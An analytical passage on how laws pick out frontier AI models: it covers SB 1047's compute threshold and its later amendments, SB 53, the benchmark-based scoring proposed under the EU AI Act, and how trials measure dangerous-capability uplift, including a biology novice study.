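The argument about inherent risk is more serious, but it assumes that the 10²⁶ threshold was meant to identify dangerous models. Wiener had presented it more modestly, as the point at which testing becomes prudent. The committee itself wrote that models above it might "end up being completely harmless". *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticizes the change for making the bill more costly without making anyone safer. That criticism is probably too strong, because a developer assessing its own model has an interest in finding it harmless, and the committee's version stopped developers from avoiding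 the duties that way. Legislators could also have dealt with that problem by requiring independent tests before granting the exemption.

The exemption had been especially important to developers of open-source models. They feared that the bill would hold them responsible for copies they could not control, and that its shutdown duty would make open release impossible. On their page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the sponsors responded that a developer could release any covered model openly if it ran safety tests and reasonably determined that the model had no highly hazardous capabilities. This condition was hard for an open model to meet, because anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. The committee addressed part of the complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. But with the exemption gone, a developer whose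 open model passed every test would still have the other duties.

The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm", because the two terms referred to the same list and using one throughout seemed simpler. It was dissatisfied with the words "significantly more difficult" as well. If an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its developer could argue that a person with a knife might have done the same. Wiener and the sponsors had wanted to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the new text instead excluded harms from publicly accessible information. The committee admitted that this was imperfect, because another advanced model might have put the information online.

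### Critical harm in the final text

Wiener announced the last major amendments on 15 August. Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave the power to update the compute threshold to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance", because nobody can foresee every harm. False statements would no longer count as perjury.

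The last version of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, kept the list of harms with some changes. Mass casualties from a cyber attack or an autonomous model now also counted as critical harm, even without $500 million of damage. The text excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model, which partly addressed the committee's earlier concern. According to Calvin, a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would still qualify, even though experts could read the papers.

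Capability still mattered, but only after a model was in scope. Before releasing a covered model, its developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Even after a reassuring result, the developer still had to publish a safety protocol, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance.

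### Three models under the first and last versions

This comparison uses three hypothetical models, with costs again based on Heim and Koessler's prices. The first is cheap to train but performs as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The second is expensive to train but weak, because its developer used poor data. The third is another company's covered model, fine-tuned on virology data until it can help someone make a biological weapon.

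| Model | Compute and cost | Version of 7 February | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and strong | 8 × 10²⁴ operations, $5.6 million | Covered, with an exemption if tests rule out hazardous capabilities | Not covered |
| Expensive and weak | 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $140 million | Covered, but likely to qualify for the exemption | Covered, with all duties |
| Fine-tuned for virology | 10²³ operations of fine-tuning, $70,000 | Main duties stay with the original developer | No duties for the company that fine-tuned it |

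Under the February text, the developer of a strong model that was cheap to train would have had to test it for hazardous capabilities, and the results would have determined most of the developer's duties. The June amendments removed the testing requirement for such models, and the final text did not restore it.

The February text treats the expensive, weak model sensibly, though probably only after training. Few companies plan to spend $140 million on a weak model, so the developer could hardly have predicted before training that the model would score below a harmless one. After testing, the developer could have certified the model and avoided most of the duties. The final text has no such exemption, so this developer has the same duties as the developer of the best model in the world.

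Neither version of the bill handled the fine-tuned model well. The February version treated every modified copy as a "derivative model", however much work had gone into it, and put the main duties on the original developer. That developer had to consider what fine-tuning might bring out, so it could not safely certify a model that became dangerous after $70,000 of extra training. But the company that gave the model its dangerous skill did not have to assess the model.

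The final version of the bill made a company that fine-tuned a model responsible only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly committee had already doubted that an amount of compute could mark the point where a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and perhaps unreliable figures, so those examples would equal about one part in 65 million of its training data.

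The final wording also left a gap for inexpensive fine-tuned copies. The original developer remained responsible for a "covered model derivative", but a fine-tuned copy counted as one only if the fine-tuning stayed within 3 × 10²⁵ operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $70,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since the original developer's protocol still had to address the risks of later modifications. They probably added the $10 million minimum to the definition of a derivative by mistake.

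### The veto

Both chambers approved the final text at the end of August 2024. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions of large systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) quotes him as agreeing with Wiener that California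 could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanting rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's complaint about size and cost was fair to the bill he received, but it would have been much less fair to the February version, which covered cheaper models with similar general performance. Wiener removed that condition because smaller developers feared it, and this exposed the bill to the opposite criticism, that it covered too few models. But restoring the February text would not have met all of Newsom's objections. A specialised biology model with modest general scores would have fallen outside that version too, and no test of a model's capabilities can show whether a hospital or a bank will rely on it.

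### What later laws kept

In 2025 Wiener proposed a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and focused on making developers publish their safety practices. The 8 July 2025 version applied to any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The Attorney General could update that definition from 2027, but had to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The first two criteria favour a compute threshold over a capability test.

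The July version also required the Attorney General to report to the legislature, with a proposal, if smaller developers or those well behind the frontier seemed to create substantial catastrophic risk. Only a new law could bring those developers into scope. The drafters evidently knew that a compute threshold might miss dangerous models, and preferred to let the legislature, rather than an official, widen the scope.

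The Assembly committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to protect start-ups. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 with a threshold of $500 million. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended against revenue triggers, but SB 53 uses revenue only in combination with compute, which addresses their concern about industrial giants. A small company with an exceptionally capable model is still exempt from the heaviest duties.

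New York's legislature stayed closer to the final version of SB 1047. Its RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This would have included some cheap, strong models but left out equally strong ones built in other ways. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

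In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme. This bill also uses compute to select models for testing and considers their capabilities only once testing begins.

SB 53 treats capability similarly. The July version listed four "dangerous capabilities": expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; conducting or assisting a cyber attack; committing serious crimes with little human involvement; and evading the control of the developer or user. These resemble SB 1047's hazardous capabilities, but the bill put the harm thresholds in its definition of "catastrophic risk" instead. That definition required a dangerous capability to contribute to the death or serious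 injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The enacted law lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and moved a revised list of dangerous conduct into the definition of catastrophic risk.

Something like the old exemption also returned in July. A developer's safety protocol had to explain how, if at all, the developer excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk. The exclusion applied only to that protocol and needed no certificate, but the developer had to publish its reasoning.

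The Assembly committee also wanted developers to publish capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeded one and describe what they had done in response. The enacted law requires the larger developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state lets each developer choose its own thresholds but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. Two developers can therefore set different thresholds for biological weapons capabilities and both comply.

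## Measuring general capability and setting the line

California leaves thresholds to each developer, but in the EU someone has to turn the AI Act's phrase "most advanced" into a number. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the fullest attempt, and one of the six outside studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published. It proposes testing each model on several benchmarks, combining the results into one score, and comparing that score with a chosen reference model's. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method would count as an "appropriate" tool under Article 51.

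### Choosing and running the benchmarks

Under their criteria, a benchmark qualifies if researchers and companies already use it widely, if it measures general skills or adds a skill that the others don't test, and if it still distinguishes between the best models. Its questions must be public so that developers can test their own models, although they can then leak into training data. As a rule of thumb, a run should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

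They propose six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option exam questions on many academic subjects. GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, level 5 of MATH contains that collection's hardest mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming exercises. The other two are subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which the model uses tools to repair software or build machine-learning systems.

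The regulator would prescribe the test conditions. On the first four benchmarks, the model reasons step by step without seeing worked examples, and testers average three runs, except on MMLU-Pro, where they use one. On the last two, the model gets a command line, a Python interpreter and a code editor. Better tools would bring out more capability, but the tests are only meant to compare models under equal conditions.

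### From four results to one score

The worked example uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models, with data from about February 2025. It first rescales each benchmark by its average and spread, so that a test with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. It then combines the results using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method for finding the main pattern in a table. PCA treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its four rescaled results. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, the points form a long, thin cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component, and a model's position along it becomes its score.

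To score a model, a tester writes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by that benchmark's weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. For GPT-4o the products are:

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

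The products add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o scores 0.98. The study reports 0.993 because it uses unrounded weights. The average score of the 33 models is 0, and a perfect model would score 4.90.

GPQA Diamond has the largest weight. The models' results lie closer together on GPQA than on HumanEval, so each percentage point on GPQA counts for more. After rescaling, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each, so the larger weight doesn't mean that science matters more than programming.

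The paper also proposes a simpler version, in which the regulator takes a plain average or sets the weights itself. In the paper's data, a plain average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o as the PCA formula. A regulator would therefore lose very little by using the average, which a judge could check by hand.

### What happens at the line

PCA ranks the models but does not determine where the legal line should go. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference model, but called the choice arbitrary and said OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. With the line at GPT-4o's score of 0.993, nine of the 33 models qualify, including GPT-4o.

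Mistral Large 2411 scores 0.942 and misses the line by 0.051. It could close that gap by scoring about 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, or three or four more of the 198 questions. Its current result there corresponds to 83 correct answers, and GPT-4o's to 87.

A test of 198 questions can't reliably measure such a small difference. If the questions are a sample of all the similar ones the examiners could have asked, a result *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/198), or 3.5 points for Mistral Large, which is more than twice the gap. With the error from HumanEval's 164 problems included, the whole score has a standard error of about 0.13. On a new set of equally hard questions, a model exactly as good as Mistral Large's results suggest would score above 0.993 about one time in three, and GPT-4o would fall below its own line half the time. Averaging three runs reduces the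 randomness in a model's answers but not the error from the choice of questions.

If the regulator treated every model within one standard error of GPT-4o as a match, Mistral Large would qualify, but the line would only move down to about 0.86. GPT-4o mini would miss that line by 0.065, again well within the standard error.

Larger gaps are more informative. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.827 and passes easily, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.523 and clearly fails. The AI Act's presumption, set at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, gives the opposite result for both, covering Llama but not DeepSeek-V3. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By its developer's figures, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama used all 405 billion parameters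 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama on each of the four benchmarks, so no choice of positive weights could have put Llama ahead. But the contrast with the compute test depends on the reference model. If the line were set at o1-preview, an early version of o1 with a score of 2.792, both models would fall below it, leaving only o1-preview and o3-mini in the class.

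### The three-step screening

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so the study proposes screening models in stages, with illustrative cut-offs. A developer starts with MMLU-Pro and can stop if the model scores below 65%. The remaining models then take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only the models still left take the other tests, including the expensive ones that involve tools, and receive an overall score. In the table of 33 models, MMLU-Pro alone removes 19 and keeps all nine that reach GPT-4o's score.

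In the second step, a model is eliminated if it scores lower than "40% and 45% respectively", which could mean either that one low score is enough or that both must be low. Llama 3.1 405B, with 35.9% and 45.2%, is eliminated under the first reading but goes on to the last step under the second. The outcome is the same either way because Llama also fails on the overall score, but a binding rule would have to be clearer.

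Screening can also remove a strong but uneven model. Suppose a developer trains a small model mainly on mathematics and code, and it gets 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA Diamond, 88% on MATH level 5 and 94% on HumanEval. Its overall score would be 2.26, far above GPT-4o's, but nobody would calculate it because the model missed the first cut-off by one point.

### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether changes to the data alter the ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and 0 if half the pairs reverse. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so tau can be converted to a number of reversed pairs.

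| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs out of 528 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors of about 2.5 points | 0.966 | 9 |
| Random errors of about 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| HumanEval left out | 0.932 | 18 |
| MMLU-Pro left out | 0.913 | 23 |
| MMLU-Pro and HumanEval both left out | 0.799 | 53 |

Leaving out models mattered even less. When the authors removed 20 of the 33 at random, tau still averaged 0.978. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

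That is fair for a ranking but too generous for a legal threshold. Kendall's tau counts reversals anywhere in the list, whereas a model's legal status changes only if it trades places with the reference model. Leaving out HumanEval puts Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o, whether the other three benchmarks keep their published weights or are weighted equally. The paper also describes errors of 2.5 points or more as "big perturbations", but the standard error on GPQA Diamond is more than 2.5 points.

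The first principal component accounts for 69% of the variation in the results, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. The single score therefore leaves out almost a third of the variation. Together the three components explain 93%, compared with 97% in the 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that supplied the method.

The authors call their example a proof of concept with many known failures, including a broken test run that put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom. They also filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates. At least one more entry looks wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview, but at only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Such entries affect every other model's score, because the averages, spreads and weights come from the whole table.

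They also concede that researchers have not fully shown what the components mean, and that results depend on which models and benchmarks are included. They think any policy that uses the method should be flexible enough to replace it when a better one is available.

### When benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling.

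This rule is stricter than it looks, because each of the three models could get at most one question wrong on GPQA Diamond or HumanEval, and all three would need a perfect score on the 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Many benchmarks contain questions with faulty answer keys, so good models may never get that close to 100%. The study lets the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for such errors, and in practice that decision will determine when a benchmark is retired.

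HumanEval should already have been removed. The paper describes it as plausibly saturated by May 2025, when o3-mini had scored 97.0%, missing only five problems. Under the literal rule it would have stayed, since the next two models in the table scored 95.1% and 93.9%. MATH level 5 is in a similar position, because o3-mini scored 95.2% on it and much stronger models have appeared since.

GPQA Diamond had the most room for improvement in early 2025, when the best result in the table was 71.7%. By the end of that year, Google and OpenAI were reporting results above 90%. At 92%, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the test can't reliably rank leading models that differ by a point or two, even though it isn't saturated under the rule. MMLU-Pro had less room for improvement than its best result in the table, 81.3%, suggested, because developers were already getting close to its ceiling with elaborate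 prompting.

The two benchmarks with tools are closer to how many programmers now use models, but the study gives no results or weights for them. A regulator would have to produce the results and weights, and check the automatic grading, before using the benchmarks.

The published formula can therefore still show whether a model matches GPT-4o, but not whether it matches the best models of 2026. A model that scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, 92% on GPQA Diamond and 98% on the other two benchmarks would get 4.29, which leaves a range of 0.61 points for all better models.

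Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. They expect some older models to leave the class as the threshold rises. They say the new threshold should lie between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest model outside that group. But to follow this advice, the regulator must already know which models are in the group, which the score was supposed to help decide. A new benchmark also changes the scale, so the regulator has to test the reference model again, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

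### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI designed its Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models even after individual benchmarks saturate. The index developed from the common scale that Ho and colleagues built. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, and the models don't all have to take the same ones. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected result of a model on a benchmark is

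*result* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope, which determines how quickly results improve as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. Two of the benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But when a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected result rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

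Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from the benchmark results alone. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to compare the two. Epoch AI can therefore add hard benchmarks to the index while still using easy ones to help place weaker models. PCA needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so Hobbhahn and colleagues had to estimate the missing scores.

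The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores every other model relative to these two, with a 90% interval. If a law used one of the two as its reference model, the interval would show how sure the regulator could be that another model matches it.

These scores have drawbacks for legal use. A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to get a score, so a new model may not have one when its developer must decide whether to notify. Epoch AI also warns that scores may shift slightly as new data arrive, even for models with no new results. A model close to a threshold could then change its legal status because someone tested a different model. In a thought experiment, Ho and colleagues also found that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves about doubled its influence, although the questions were the same.

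### Rating the questions: ADeLe

Both of these methods infer ability from how a particular set of models performed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the questions instead. Its system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding what other people think, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to "5 and above", and written descriptions with examples define the levels.

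GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on. To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale, plot the model's success rate at each level, and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, that level is 4.3 on the scale for natural-science knowledge.

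A model's ability score does not depend on other models, and the mix of questions affects it much less than it affects an average. Llama answered 62% of the selected natural-science questions correctly. If testers added 500 copies of the hardest ones, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its ability score of 4.3.

The ADeLe Team criticises PCA and the ECI for depending on the models in the sample. If nearly all current models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, it explains no differences between them and PCA won't find it. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because an ability that every leading model has just acquired could matter a great deal. The team also compared the abilities that benchmarks claim to measure with those their questions require. For MMLU-Pro, only one of six abilities was both claimed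 and measured, and the same was true of MATH.

The first version of ADeLe, from March 2025, covers only text, and its developers want newer versions because models have since become much stronger. Some of its scales also have few questions at the highest levels, where a regulator would need to tell leading models apart.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, proposes using ADeLe to answer the earlier question under the AI Act of whether a model is general-purpose at all. It reduces the abilities to four broad areas, discusses several ways of averaging them, and leaves the threshold to policymakers.

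The choice of average affects how uneven models rank. Suppose one model has levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 in four areas, and another has 3.5 in all four. The uneven model's ordinary mean is 4.0, which ranks it above the even one. Its geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is 3.3, and its harmonic mean, which penalises low values most, is 2.5, so either of these ranks it below. The geometric and harmonic means are therefore better for identifying broadly competent models, but unsuitable for detecting exceptional strength in one area.

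### What one number hides

Results on most benchmarks rise together, which is the best argument for a single score. Ho and colleagues found that their single-score model predicted results fairly well, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated several Claude models on GeoBench, a benchmark that includes images.

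Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general component, which captures about half of the variation in that data. The next component combines strength at multi-step computer tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, hence the title. This component is only borderline statistically significant.

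The post considers two explanations for the general pattern. There may be one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working separately on many skills because customers want them all. The difference matters to regulators because a high score is a sign of strength in untested skills if there is one underlying ability, but a much weaker sign if developers build each skill separately. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate skills.

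The clearest difficulty with a general index is that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security. A law could use these too, but it would have to set a line for each one.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because capability has no unit as temperature does. The ECI's apparently equal units follow from the choice of the S-shaped curve in its formula, and other curves might fit the data equally well. The essay also suggests that part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from a wave of new benchmarks that happened to suit the new reasoning models.

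Epoch AI agrees that a single ECI value means nothing by itself, but says that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues tried to give their scale a practical meaning by relating it to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The two measures correlated well, with an R² of 0.85, though Ho and colleagues call such interpretations fairly speculative. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that because the ECI is not tied to any outside quantity, it can combine many benchmarks, but its values are harder to interpret.

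The objection is strong against claims about the speed of progress but weaker against a legal threshold, which often requires only ranking the models.

### Four ways to place the line

A legislator can set the line using a fixed score, a reference model, a distance behind the best model, or a top group. The table applies several versions of these options to the study's 33 models.

| Rule | Line | Models in the class | Nearest model outside |
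|---|---|---|---|
| Match GPT-4o, or a fixed score of 0.993 | 0.993 | 9 | Mistral Large 2411, by 0.051 |
| Match o1-preview | 2.792 | 2 | o1-mini, by 0.267 |
| Within 1 point of the best | 2.107 | 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 0.008 |
| Within 2 points of the best | 1.107 | 8 | GPT-4o, by 0.114 |
| Top five | 1.827 | 5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.048 |
| Above the widest gap in the top ten | between 1.337 and 1.779 | 6 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, by 0.442 |

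With a fixed threshold score, every model already in the class stays there, and each new model that reaches the score joins it. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have worked this way with its 2024 performance level. A fixed score suits a legislator who thinks that danger begins at a certain level of ability. But the score is tied to one version of the scale, so after the regulator replaces a benchmark, 0.993 no longer represents the same performance.

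A reference model solves that problem as long as testers can still run it, because they can test it on the new benchmark and use its score to set the line there. It also needs no unit of capability. The hard part is choosing the reference model. In this table, that choice can change the class from nine models to two, a far larger effect than any of the statistical refinements would have.

Setting the line at a fixed distance behind the best model is closer to the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models, but the distance needs a meaningful unit. Tiny differences in score can also decide which models are included. With a distance of two points, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B is included by a margin of 0.001.

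The distance can also be a length of time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.65. A distance of one year therefore puts the line at 2.10. Nine of the 17 well-known models they list are above it, and GPT-4.5, at 2.09, is just below it. But their estimate of the yearly gain ranges from 0.45 to 0.67, so the line could be anywhere from 2.20 to 1.98, with eight to ten of the listed models above it.

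Converting a capability gap from one scale to another is also awkward. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which measures how far the models in academic studies are behind the best available, set a threshold in ECI points. To find the equivalent on two other scales, it took the value at the same percentile of its sample of papers. This gave 94.7 points on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and 5.0 on the Artificial Analysis index. A different sample could give different equivalents.

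Designating a top group requires only a ranking of the models, and the group's size can stay constant. But whether a model is in the group then depends on what other companies release, and one company can fill several places. OpenAI made all three of the best models in the table, so a rule for the top three would have regulated no other company. Counting only each company's best model would avoid this but leave out other models that are just as capable.

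The last row of the table shows the threshold placed, as advised, between the weakest model inside the group and the strongest outside it. A line in the middle of that gap, at about 1.56, would be 0.22, or 1.7 standard errors, from the nearest model on either side. Each of those two models would then have about a one in twenty chance of landing on the wrong side if tested on new questions. If the threshold were instead set at a reference model's score, that model would sit exactly on the line. The advantage of using the gap would last only until someone released a model that scored close to the line, such as 1.5.

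## Testing for hazardous capabilities

A high score on a general index does not show that a model can help someone make a weapon. A legislator concerned about that harm has to write it into the law, as SB 1047 did with its list of harms, and a regulator then has to test for it. The regulator cannot ask people to make the weapon, so it needs a safe task similar enough to the dangerous one for the result to apply to both.

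### From a harm to a test

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes how its member AI companies use threat modelling to find test tasks. Specialists work out who would cause the harm and how, and look for the step that stops most such people today. Testers choose a task that represents this step, decide what result counts as a pass, and compare it with what people can do without the model.

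| Step | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A biological weapon that causes mass casualties | $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure |
| Actor | A novice with little laboratory experience | An unskilled person who gives a model access to a network |
| Bottleneck | Hands-on laboratory work | Linking dozens of steps across many machines |
| Stand-in task | Producing a harmless virus | Taking over a simulated company network |
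| Pass mark | A set increase in the share of novices who succeed | A set number of complete attacks |
| Baseline | Novices with only a search engine | The same person without the model, or with an older one |

Each row involves a choice that can change the result. If the actor is a trained virologist, the main obstacle may be coming up with a new idea rather than laboratory skill, and a trial with students would test the wrong thing. The baseline has to follow the statute. Under the first version of SB 1047, the comparison group could have used older models that the bill did not cover. The final version excluded information available elsewhere, which suits a comparison group with a search engine. Comparing against a group that uses last year's best model would measure only what the new model adds to the old one.

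The pass mark is the hardest choice to justify. The Forum reports that developers often use expert performance. If a novice with the model stays well below a PhD-level virologist on the key tasks, they conclude that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. A statute could instead choose a doubling of the novices' success rate, but no experiment can show that doubling is the right figure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that the authority publicly fix an acceptable failure rate before engineers test against it, as aviation does with one failure in a billion hours for flight control. The paper is about systems such as automatic brakes, but the same division of labour makes sense for weapons, because engineers have no special authority on how much extra risk a society should accept.

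The Forum's members use tests that require very different amounts of resources. In a relative assessment, they check whether a new model scores below one they have already judged safe. SB 1047's shortcut was based on the same idea. A bottleneck assessment tests one critical skill, often with expert-written questions or red-teaming, in which specialists try to misuse the model. In a threat simulation, people or models carry out a long part of the harmful process with safe materials. This is the most realistic method, but the Forum doubts that developers have the resources to use it for every model.

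### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

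Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks together modelled how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, to assemble two loops of DNA with exactly the right sequence, and to produce a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

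Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Given five successes in the internet group, the difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if at least 13 people with models had finished, a success rate about two and a half times the internet group's.

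Partial progress looks a little better for the models. In the cell task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and a larger share of the model group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised a pooled analysis, which suggests that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences in the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

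Novices gained far more on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. One possible explanation is that written advice does little to make up for a lack of laboratory skill, though Hong's trial was too small to establish that. If it is right, a regulator who relied only on computer tasks would overestimate the danger from novices.

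A regulator could cite Hong's trial only as evidence that models of mid-2025 probably did not triple the rate at which briefly trained novices completed this work. The trial would not support a finding that the models gave no help, or that they gave dangerous help, and it is no basis for judging a model released in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The laboratory also supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon. The researchers changed the pass mark for the virus task after the trial had ended, though before they knew who had been in which group. Scientists can accept that change, but a developer contesting a designation would certainly raise it.

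### Simulated attacks on company networks

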